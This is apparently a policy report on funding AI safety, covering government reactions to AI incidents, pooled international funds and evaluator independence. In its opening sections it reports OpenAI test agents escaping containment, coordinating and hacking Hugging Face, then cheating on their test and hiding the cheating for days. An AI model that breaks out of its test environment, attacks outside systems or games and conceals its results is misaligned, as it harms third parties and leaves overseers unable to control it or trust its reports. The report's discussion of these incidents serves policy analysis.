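In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could fix their software first. The warning came from the model's developer, and the public had not seen any damage. Two months later the House science committee approved its bill for the American center, but that bill is only an authorisation.

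The Hugging Face breach in July came closer to a classic focusing event. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later described it to a Senate subcommittee. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating.

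The political reaction began at once. On 23 July the White House said it was monitoring the incident (Revell, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry with a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Altman declined to appear at the hearing on 30 September. Hawley argued there that AI companies should have to pay for the damage their systems cause, and the law professor Paul Ohm urged strict liability for the worst harms, meaning a company would have to pay even if it had not been careless.

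Senators disagreed about slowing AI down. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would not do the same. Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and several proposed solutions but lacked political agreement.

In September President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Trump also commissioned his science advisers to write a report on AI risks, but the American center's annual allocation did not rise.

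Britain did increase its funding. Hürriyet Daily News linked the October package, including an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, to growing concern about incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The government could act quickly because it also had a Budget scheduled for that month and an established institute with plans for the next four years. The incidents probably made the increase larger or earlier, but nobody has shown how much the institute would have received without them. The United States had a center too, so having an institute was not enough to guarantee more money.

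| Development | Public money | Law | Statements and voluntary action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2022) and Bletchley summit (2023) | £100m in Britain; up to $10m in the United States | Extra duties in the EU's AI Act | Bletchley Declaration |
| Restricted release of Mythos (April 2026) | No clear link to any new budget | None | Early access for selected organisations |
| Hugging Face breach (July 2026) | Probably part of Britain's October increase | Proposals only | Senate inquiry and hearing; company promises |
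| US safety pact (September 2026) | None | None | Companies' promises to police themselves |
| British package (October 2026) | £120m more for the institute | None | Ministers' statements on AI threats |

### Relying on near misses

Governments usually learn from a disaster by investigating it and spending money to prevent a repeat. This fails if the first full disaster is irreversible. If people permanently lost control of an advanced AI system, later spending might not be able to correct the mistake. Protection against such a risk has to depend on theory, tests and near misses.

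Asteroid policy is the best evidence that governments can act before a disaster kills many people. Chapman told Congress that impacts had killed few people, if any, in recorded history, yet NASA adopted its first target for finding asteroids that year. Craters, a comet's collision with another planet and a false alarm were enough to prompt the decision.

But 18 years passed between the Alvarez hypothesis and a modest asteroid survey. That delay was tolerable for asteroids. Chapman put the yearly chance of an impact that could threaten civilisation at one in a few hundred thousand, so the total risk over 18 years was less than one in 10,000. If the yearly risk from AI were one in 1,000, the total risk over the same period would be about 1.8 per cent.

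The Jupiter impact also let people see a full-scale collision from a safe distance. AI has no equivalent, and the nearest substitute is a controlled test that uncovers a dangerous ability in a model. Funding these tests may therefore also produce the warnings that persuade legislators to spend more. But a badly contained test can itself cause harm, as the Hugging Face breach shows.

Near misses are also easier to hide in AI, and legislators cannot react to those they never hear about. Independent astronomers can all see the same asteroid, but an AI company may be the only one to see how its model behaved. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim raised the concern that companies may never report many incidents publicly.

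Even a public near miss can reassure people. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people gave similar ratings to a manager whose space mission escaped failure by luck and one whose mission simply succeeded. Legislators could similarly conclude from the Hugging Face breach that companies can cope with runaway agents. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, urged senators to draw the opposite lesson, calling such incidents "our warning shots."

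### Paying to prevent the last disaster

Money that follows an event tends to go to whatever the event made visible. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), Birkland argues that American disaster planning followed this pattern after the September 2001 attacks. Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security, although the attacks had revealed no great failure in emergency management. Officials paid more attention to terrorism and less to floods and storms. Birkland thinks this shift left the government less able to respond when Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005. The storm might have overwhelmed the older system too.

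Deegan notes another common bias in *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making*, towards response and relief over prevention. Some biodefence spending may also have created new risks. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters, though outside experts later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. The surge in funding greatly increased the number of laboratories and people handling dangerous microbes.

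The Hugging Face incident could distort AI spending in a similar way, because its most visible part was a cyberattack. OpenAI responded with its $1 billion offer of cyberdefence, and Britain's October package gave cyberdefence almost as much as it gave AI safety. Much of this support is useful. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, told senators that an AI-assisted attack on a Mexican water utility failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. But better passwords would not stop an agent from deceiving its developers. Painter called the hacking "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort to cheat and conceal the cheating. Hobbhahn's proposals address that problem more directly, with independent tests throughout development, closer monitoring and models whose reasoning people can still read.

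Officials can best guard against a badly aimed surge in spending by preparing a costed plan before the event. Congress had no agreed figure to vote on when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jay Obernolte had withdrawn his amendment for a larger American center a month earlier.

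## International funds that pool countries' money

Even a government with a costed plan for AI safety would be paying for research that also protects other countries. A pooled fund lets governments share the cost, but it does not by itself stop countries from benefiting without contributing.

Suppose ten countries each gain 20 cents' worth of safety from every dollar anyone spends on it, and all ten agree to spend a dollar. Each then pays $1 and gets $2 worth of safety. But a country that signs and doesn't pay still gets $1.80 worth from the other nine, and keeps its dollar. No court can reliably force a government to pay, so a fund has to reward countries that pay or penalise those that don't.

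An international fund for published safety research only has to share the cost, because the research, like asteroid deflection, can help everyone even if one country does it alone. A fund to keep every developer from releasing a dangerous model may also have to pay poorer or reluctant countries to take part, because a single country that stays out could undo the effort.

| Fund | How money arrives | Who decides | What recipients must do |
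|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Yearly bill to every member | Member states, through a board and an annual conference | Declare nuclear material and admit inspectors, under safeguards agreements |
| IAEA Nuclear Security Fund | Gifts at any time | The agency, within limits that donors can set | Ask for help and agree a plan |
| Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol | Contributions from richer countries, fixed for three years | A committee with equal numbers of richer and developing countries | Phase out listed chemicals on schedule and report their use |
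| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | Pledges from governments and foundations, mostly for five years | A board of independent experts and investors | Develop vaccines and share them fairly |
| Pandemic Fund | Pledges from governments and foundations | A board with equal numbers of donor and recipient countries | Propose a project and add money of their own |

### Bills and gifts at the atomic agency

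The International Atomic Energy Agency reports an operational regular budget of €435.8 million for 2025. Members owe contributions under a formula that closely follows the United Nations scale of assessments, and have 30 days to pay after the agency requests payment.

Many members of the International Atomic Energy Agency pay their contributions well after they are due. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, and called the increase unprecedented. In June 2026 the agency's director general warned that it could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year, according to EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

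The penalty for not paying is weak. A member can lose its vote in the agency once its arrears equal two years of contributions, so a government can be more than a year behind and still vote. The agency has to pay its inspectors every month, even when contributions are late.

The IAEA set up the Nuclear Security Fund after the attacks of September 2001 and finances it through voluntary contributions. The fund helps countries guard nuclear material and detect smuggling, and typically receives a few tens of millions of euros a year. The agency's *Resource Mobilization and the Nuclear Security Fund* counts 26 donors between 2020 and 2024, although the agency has about 180 member states. Most countries therefore benefit from better-guarded uranium without contributing. The largest contributions exceed €11 million, and the smallest are a few thousand euros.

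The agency's accounts suggest that voluntary contributions are also less dependable than the assessed contributions it bills members for. In 2024 its revenue from assessed contributions rose by 2 per cent, while total voluntary revenue fell by 11.4 per cent. But assessed revenue can include money that members owe and have not paid, so the accounts make assessed contributions look more reliable than they are. An advantage of voluntary funds is that a few willing countries can start one without waiting for the rest to agree.

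### The ozone fund's three-year budgets

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries the extra cost of replacing chemicals that damage the ozone layer or warm the climate. Every three years, an expert panel estimates how much these countries will need, and the members of the Montreal Protocol then agree on a total. For 2024 to 2026, they agreed on a record of just under $1 billion, according to the IISD, a Canadian research institute. For 2027 to 2029, the panel's estimates ranged from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, the UN's environment programme, UNEP, reported in July 2026. The members were due to negotiate the final figure in November.

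The fund usually releases money in stages, as a country proves that it is using less of a chemical. This has worked well for HCFCs, a family of refrigerants. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) found that the 147 developing countries in the scheme were ahead of their required cuts. The campaign group also criticised the fund for spending too slowly, and worried that these countries had produced more HCFCs than they consumed in every year since 2014.

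This success had causes besides money. The Montreal Protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave countries a reason to join. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and anyone could measure how much of the old chemicals a country bought.

An AI fund would have more difficulty punishing countries that stayed out. It could reserve its research for members, but everyone would then be exposed to models that non-members built without its safety methods. Access to advanced chips would be a stronger reward, but the United States and a few allies control much of the supply and would have to agree to use it this way.

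### Public and philanthropic money for pandemics

CEPI pays for vaccines against diseases that might cause the next epidemic. It was an early funder of the Oxford–AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine, and manufacturers went on to supply billions of doses. Yet its next fundraising round, in 2022, raised only about $1.5 billion of the $3.5 billion it wanted, and $236 million of that was left over from its Covid work.

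The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical charity, promised $300 million of the new money in 2022, according to Devex, an international aid news service. That was 23 per cent of the new pledges, as much as Japan gave and twice what the United States promised. Their early announcement may have encouraged governments, but several previous donors still gave nothing.

CEPI is seeking $2.5 billion for 2027 to 2031, according to GloPID-R's *CEPI Launch of CEPI 3.0*. In May 2026 CEPI announced €73.7 million from the European Union and $12 million from Singapore, together less than a twentieth of the target. KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* reports that the United States has paid more than the $150 million it pledged in 2022. But the US aid agency that represented the country among CEPI's investors closed in 2025, so a new pledge is harder to predict.

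The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, helps countries detect and contain outbreaks. The Pandemic Fund (2026) reports $1.4 billion in grants, plus $4 billion from recipient countries and $6.1 billion from international partners. It says it mobilised all $11.5 billion, although governments and partners would surely have spent some of their share anyway. Requests for grants came to more than six times the money available. In 2024 the fund had pledges of $982 million towards a target of at least $2 billion, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*.

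The Pandemic Fund was able to act quickly because it already had money. On 17 May 2026, the World Health Organization declared an Ebola outbreak in Central and Eastern Africa an international emergency. Within two weeks, the fund's board had approved emergency procedures that made as much as $220.6 million available, according to its *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026).

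Two larger health funds show how much a fund can lose when a big donor cuts or withholds money. Devex reported that Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, asked for $11.9 billion for five years and got pledges of just over $9 billion after the Trump administration said it would cut American support. The United States later lost its seat on Gavi's board. The Biden administration pledged $6 billion for 2023 to 2025 to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Think Global Health found that the fund had received only $3.12 billion of this, even though Congress had approved the money.

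### A $500 million AI safety fund on the UN scale

The United Nations charges its members according to a scale that the General Assembly revises every three years. The scale starts with each country's share of world income, lowers the rate for poor or heavily indebted countries, and then applies a maximum of 22 per cent and a minimum of 0.001 per cent. The table applies the rates for 2025 to 2027 to a hypothetical AI safety fund that spends $500 million a year. The last two columns show what the remaining members would pay to reach the same total if the largest contributors refused to join.

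| Country | UN rate | Owes, everyone in | Owes, without the United States | Owes, without the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $110.0m | – | – |
| China | 20.004% | $100.0m | $128.2m | – |
| Japan | 6.930% | $34.7m | $44.4m | $59.7m |
| Germany | 5.692% | $28.5m | $36.5m | $49.1m |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $20.0m | $25.6m | $34.4m |

If every country joined, these five would pay $293 million, and the smallest contributors would owe $5,000 each. The American share would be 11 times the annual allocation of the US AI center, and Britain's would be about a quarter of its institute's planned budget.

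If the United States and China stayed out and nobody else paid more, the fund would still have $290 million a year, more than three times the British institute's planned budget and plenty for research grants and testing. Raising even that much through the UN would be difficult. The IISD reports that the UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion after a cut of $270 million, so the fund's full $500 million would equal about a seventh of it.

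The scale also doesn't account for where the risk comes from. Luxembourg would pay according to its income, although it has no leading AI developer, and the American share would stop at the ceiling however many developers the country had. A formula based on AI revenue or computing power would charge the countries that create the risk more directly, but nearly the whole bill would fall on two countries that could refuse to join.

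### What countries already share

The network of national AI institutes has announced no common budget. Governments founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

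Britain coordinates the network, and the members share methods. In July 2026 they met in Seoul, around the time they finished their first joint guidance for third-party evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. France's institute separately published advice on what to test first when money, time and computing power are short. It recommended working out which decision the results will inform, and starting with tests that need few resources and show whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

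Common methods can save money because institutes don't have to repeat one another's work, but members also have national aims. NIST (2026), the American center's parent institute, says the center will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Some pairs of members have closer arrangements. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share more information and explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

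The Alignment Project, which the British institute leads, comes closest to a pooled fund for AI safety research. It began with companies, philanthropists, and British and Canadian public bodies. Australia's AI institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and others joined later.

The Alignment Project received over 800 applications from researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The fund has divided its £27 million among more than 60 projects, an average of just under £450,000 each. Outside scientists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, advise the fund. Its partners may consider paying for projects above the usual £1 million limit, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

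The Alignment Project shows that governments can combine money with companies and donors and give it to researchers abroad. It does not show whether states will keep covering one another's costs, because only three governments have joined and no treaty obliges them to contribute.

### The United Nations and AI

The main United Nations proposal for an AI fund is meant to widen access to the technology. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and training. The secretary-general, António Guterres, later set a target of $3 billion. Some of this spending might improve safety, because a country with a trained workforce and its own computers could examine AI models better. But most of it would help people build and use AI, so counting the fund as safety funding would be misleading.

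In July 2026, all UN members met in Geneva for their first meeting specifically on AI governance, according to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for advanced models to undergo compulsory tests before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that they also wanted UN members to consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance. They did not propose a fund to pay for it.

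The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. On the UN scale, those six would pay about 58 per cent of any common budget. Britain may be the easiest to persuade, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement himself.

### Proposals for a joint laboratory or fund

Several authors have proposed CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model for AI safety research. Its member states together pay more than a billion Swiss francs a year, in proportion to national income, for machines that none would build alone. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. They acknowledged that companies might refuse that access, and that the project could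 draw safety researchers away from the companies' own teams.

Other plans would move AI development into shared laboratories. The investor Ian Hogarth, shortly before he became head of Britain's AI taskforce in 2023, proposed confining the most ambitious work to a highly secure facility he called "the Island". *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposed making one international laboratory the only place allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Bengio, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), preferred a network of cooperating nonprofit laboratories, so that no single group would control the technology or be the only one able to defend against its misuse.

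In September 2024, American, Chinese and other scientists met in Venice and called for global funds for AI safety and verification (ways for one country to check that another is keeping its promises). They proposed that governments, philanthropists and companies contribute, and that the funds eventually grow to a significant fraction of worldwide spending on AI research. The scientists had no power to commit their governments.

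In December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, with the European Commission, according to the French presidency's statement *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). They are pooling public computing capacity with private investment, which Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts at €800 million over five years. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 and aims to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The seven governments could agree on this because each expects an industrial benefit, which a fund for safety alone would not offer.

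### Rivalry, secrecy and disagreement

Rivalry between the United States and China is the largest obstacle to a fund that includes every country. The Dutch think tank Clingendael (2026) says the two countries dominate advanced models, computing power and applications. It also notes that China's rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values", so a fund for alignment could lead to a dispute over whose values a model should follow. Research on detecting deception or keeping an AI agent inside a test environment would be easier to share, because both governments want AI systems that obey their operators.

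The United States and China, though rivals, have both contributed to the Nuclear Security Fund, and neither has to reveal how its weapons work to help another country install a fence. But a visiting scientist with access to an advanced AI model and details of its training could take home a method that makes a rival's models more capable. The joint laboratories would face this problem every day. A fund could avoid much of it by paying for work on models whose weights are public, though the results might not apply to the most advanced systems.

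When AI development is concentrated in one country, that country's government can block access to the models. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after an American export-control decision. A Dutch junior minister confirmed to parliament that all users had lost access and that Europe had had no say (Aerdts 2026). A pooled fund that relied on those models could have had its money, staff and experiments ready but been unable to test the models.

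Countries without a leading developer have some bargaining power. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) points to their role in supplying chips and building data centres, and suggests they could act as neutral evaluators. Astralis and Macroscopic are offering about $10 million for work on such ideas. A fund run by these countries could pay for independent tests and develop verification tools before Washington and Beijing were ready to use them.

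Countries that pool money for AI safety would still have to agree on what to prevent. A government that considers loss of control over AI a remote risk will prefer to spend on preventing cyberattacks, protecting jobs or gaining access to computing power. The Montreal Protocol dealt with unequal interests by having richer countries pay poorer ones to help them also switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI fund could try a similar bargain by offering computing power and training to countries that adopt common testing rules. That would probably attract more members, but the fund would need separate accounts for safety and access, or the more popular purpose could absorb most of the money.

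## Independence from the funder

A company, donor or government that funds safety work can shape its findings without giving an order. It can choose the questions or the researchers, or control what the researchers see and publish. Researchers may also soften their findings in the hope of another grant or a better job.

A funder's influence over which questions researchers study is hard to detect, because every finding may be true. Suppose a company pays for ten studies of how criminals could misuse its model, and none of whether the model deceives its developers. All ten teams can be honest, and the public will still learn nothing about deception from their work.

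A donor who picks researchers with similar views never has to ask them to change a conclusion. Donors sometimes make such choices openly, as when the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation over a researcher's public statements. More often, an applicant gets a polite refusal and may turn to a more popular topic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, quotes the founder of a small AI safety project that Coefficient Giving declined to fund. He described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them."

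AI companies also decide which outsiders can test an unreleased model, and on what terms. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not be invited to test the next model. These companies are also likely future employers for many evaluators, at much higher pay. The companies' own safety researchers often receive part of their pay in shares, so a finding that delays a release could cost them money.

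A funder can bias work without anyone lying, which makes the bias hard to prove in a single case. Better evidence comes from fields where researchers could compare hundreds of audits or studies.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In Gujarat, India, many polluting factories must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when the factory no longer chose or paid the auditor.

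Under the existing system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it usually cost to take the measurements properly. Auditors were probably inventing some of the readings, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate over an inaccurate report.

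The experiment lasted two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. 3ie, a nonprofit that funds impact evaluations, counts 233 plants in the group that tried a new system. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
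3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20 per cent chance of a check.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Near the end of the experiment, the agency also checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported about 85 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but the agency found that only about 56 per cent were. So in 29 per cent of cases the auditor had falsely cleared the plant. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than implausibly low ones.

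Under the new system, auditors reported 67 per cent of readings as within the limit, compared with the agency's 62 per cent. The system made a false report of compliance about 80 per cent less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

Average emissions from the plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

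The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that central payment would have worked without random assignment, because plants could still have chosen lenient auditors. They also found some evidence that pay for accuracy helped in the second year, though they had not randomised it separately.

### Company money in medical research

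Medicine has more studies of funder influence than any other field. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37).

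Conclusions were favourable 1.34 times as often in company-sponsored studies as in other studies, though Cochrane rated the evidence for this as low quality and the evidence on results as moderate quality. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their results.

Standard checks of research quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as rigorous as the others on most measures, and better at blinding, which means hiding who received the real treatment. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) explains that influence can enter earlier, through the way a company frames the question or designs the study. For example, a company could compare its new drug with too low a dose of a rival's, which could mislead doctors even if the trial were otherwise flawless.

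Nobody assigned sponsors to these studies at random, so the evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Companies may sponsor studies of products that already look promising, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. But that would not explain why sponsored authors' conclusions fitted their results less well than other authors' conclusions did.

### How far this applies to AI

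An AI evaluator that a company chooses and pays has the same reason to be lenient as a Gujarat auditor, and probably a stronger one. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year, so a team at that limit lost about a fifteenth of its work if it lost one client. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an evaluator with five of them as clients could lose a fifth of its income over one report.

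The Gujarat remedy would be harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, the agency could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. A second team can repeat a test on an AI model if the company gives it access, but no law sets a limit for deception, and much of the case for a model's safety rests on judgement. The medical evidence is more relevant, because researchers can also test an AI model carefully but ask the wrong question.

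Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because the regulator could punish polluting plants. In most of the world, an AI company could ignore an equally honest audit.

### Three evaluators' rules on company money

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, accepts no funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office.

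METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described an earlier, looser policy that allowed some donations from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. The stricter rule is expensive because METR must now turn away money from employees who are about to become some of the field's richest donors. METR also has to compete with AI companies for staff, as Barnes pointed out.

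METR still accepts extensive free use of the companies' models. Its rule also covers the companies' employees, but not their investors. METR takes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and most of the money that fund has given away came from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

Apollo Research takes the opposite approach and generally asks companies to pay the market price for its work. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should become a normal industry with fair pay. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and it accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

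These rules would stop a company from paying for a particular result. But a company could still choose not to rehire Apollo, as a Gujarat plant could with its auditor. Apollo has also received a grant from the AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund. Philanthropists also pay into the fund, so the grant ties Apollo only weakly to any one company, but it shows how hard it is to keep company money out completely.

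Coefficient Giving supplies much of Redwood Research's money. Redwood advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes the advice as consulting but gives no rule about payment. Advising Google DeepMind has not kept Redwood from publicly questioning how the company trained its Gemini 4 model.

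### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part in it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also describes Tallinn as an observer on Anthropic's board.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They have not publicly named the nonprofit. American private foundations must list their investments in public tax returns, but people can't look up a return without knowing the organisation's name. Stock-market rules don't solve this problem, because a company going public generally has to name only its executives, its directors and shareholders with more than 5 per cent.

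The transfer removed the couple's personal profit, but the shares could still affect their giving. If the nonprofit uses the shares to pay for grants, a higher share price means larger grants. An evaluation that sharply reduced Anthropic's value would reduce that part of the budget too. Stan (2026) warned in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

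Having several funders is less useful if they all have an interest in the same industry. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the OpenAI Foundation together supply about three-quarters of the nine largest funders' 2026 total on low estimates, and two-thirds on high ones. The main donors to Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were early investors in Anthropic, while the OpenAI Foundation owns a quarter of OpenAI. Coefficient depends less on AI than this suggests, because most of its money comes from a fortune that began at Facebook.

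Some of Tallinn's giving conflicts with his interests as an investor. In 2025 his fund recommended a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Tallinn as the main funder of SaferAI, which scores 12 AI companies on their safety practices. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first but has lowered the company's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5.

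An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its projects, including how it calculates the ratings, and the newsletter found no published policy on conflicts of interest. The lower scores show that SaferAI is willing to criticise Anthropic, but not that Anthropic deserved first place. Someone with no connection to Tallinn or Anthropic could check that by scoring the same evidence.

### Coefficient Giving's personal ties to Anthropic

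Holden Karnofsky co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025 after leaving the funder. Before that, he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, who had pledged to give away 80 per cent of her Anthropic shares. He said he regularly raised the conflict at the start of meetings if he was not sure the other person knew about it.

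The ties are older than Anthropic. They did not stop the funder from giving OpenAI $30 million in 2017, though it was unusually frank about them. It disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were also advising the funder.

Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, required staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could create a conflict. The list includes family, partners, close friends, past employers and mentors, and staff must update it at least once a year. These disclosures go through an extra layer of review.

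*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants, but claimed that no mechanism existed to prevent it. That claim overlooks the disclosure rules, though these have limits. Staff report their own ties, and in such a small field the reviewers may know the same people.

Comparing grants would be a better test than tracing friendships. If Coefficient's support had grown much more slowly for groups that want binding limits on AI companies than for equally capable groups that don't, that would be concerning. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of personal ties from honest disagreement about which policies work.

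### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly criticised a company that it depends on for access. It published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. The following year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could see what had changed.

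Anthropic had shared confidential material for that review, and it gave METR confidential material again for the next one. In October 2026 METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the review as questioning the method while agreeing that the risk was low.

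METR published this four weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when bad publicity could have been especially expensive. The two reviews are good evidence that an evaluator can criticise Anthropic without immediately losing access. They are weaker evidence about evaluators that rely on company fees, because METR does not. METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in October, and finding that the risk was high would be a harder test.

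METR has gained more freedom to publish. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, with no right to disclose what it found. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models for a public report on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies. METR first gave each company a private report, and the company could then approve which confidential evidence METR published. This protects trade secrets but also lets a company withhold the most embarrassing evidence.

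### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was its technical contact with METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

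OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave a different account in a public letter and in posts of their own:

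- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
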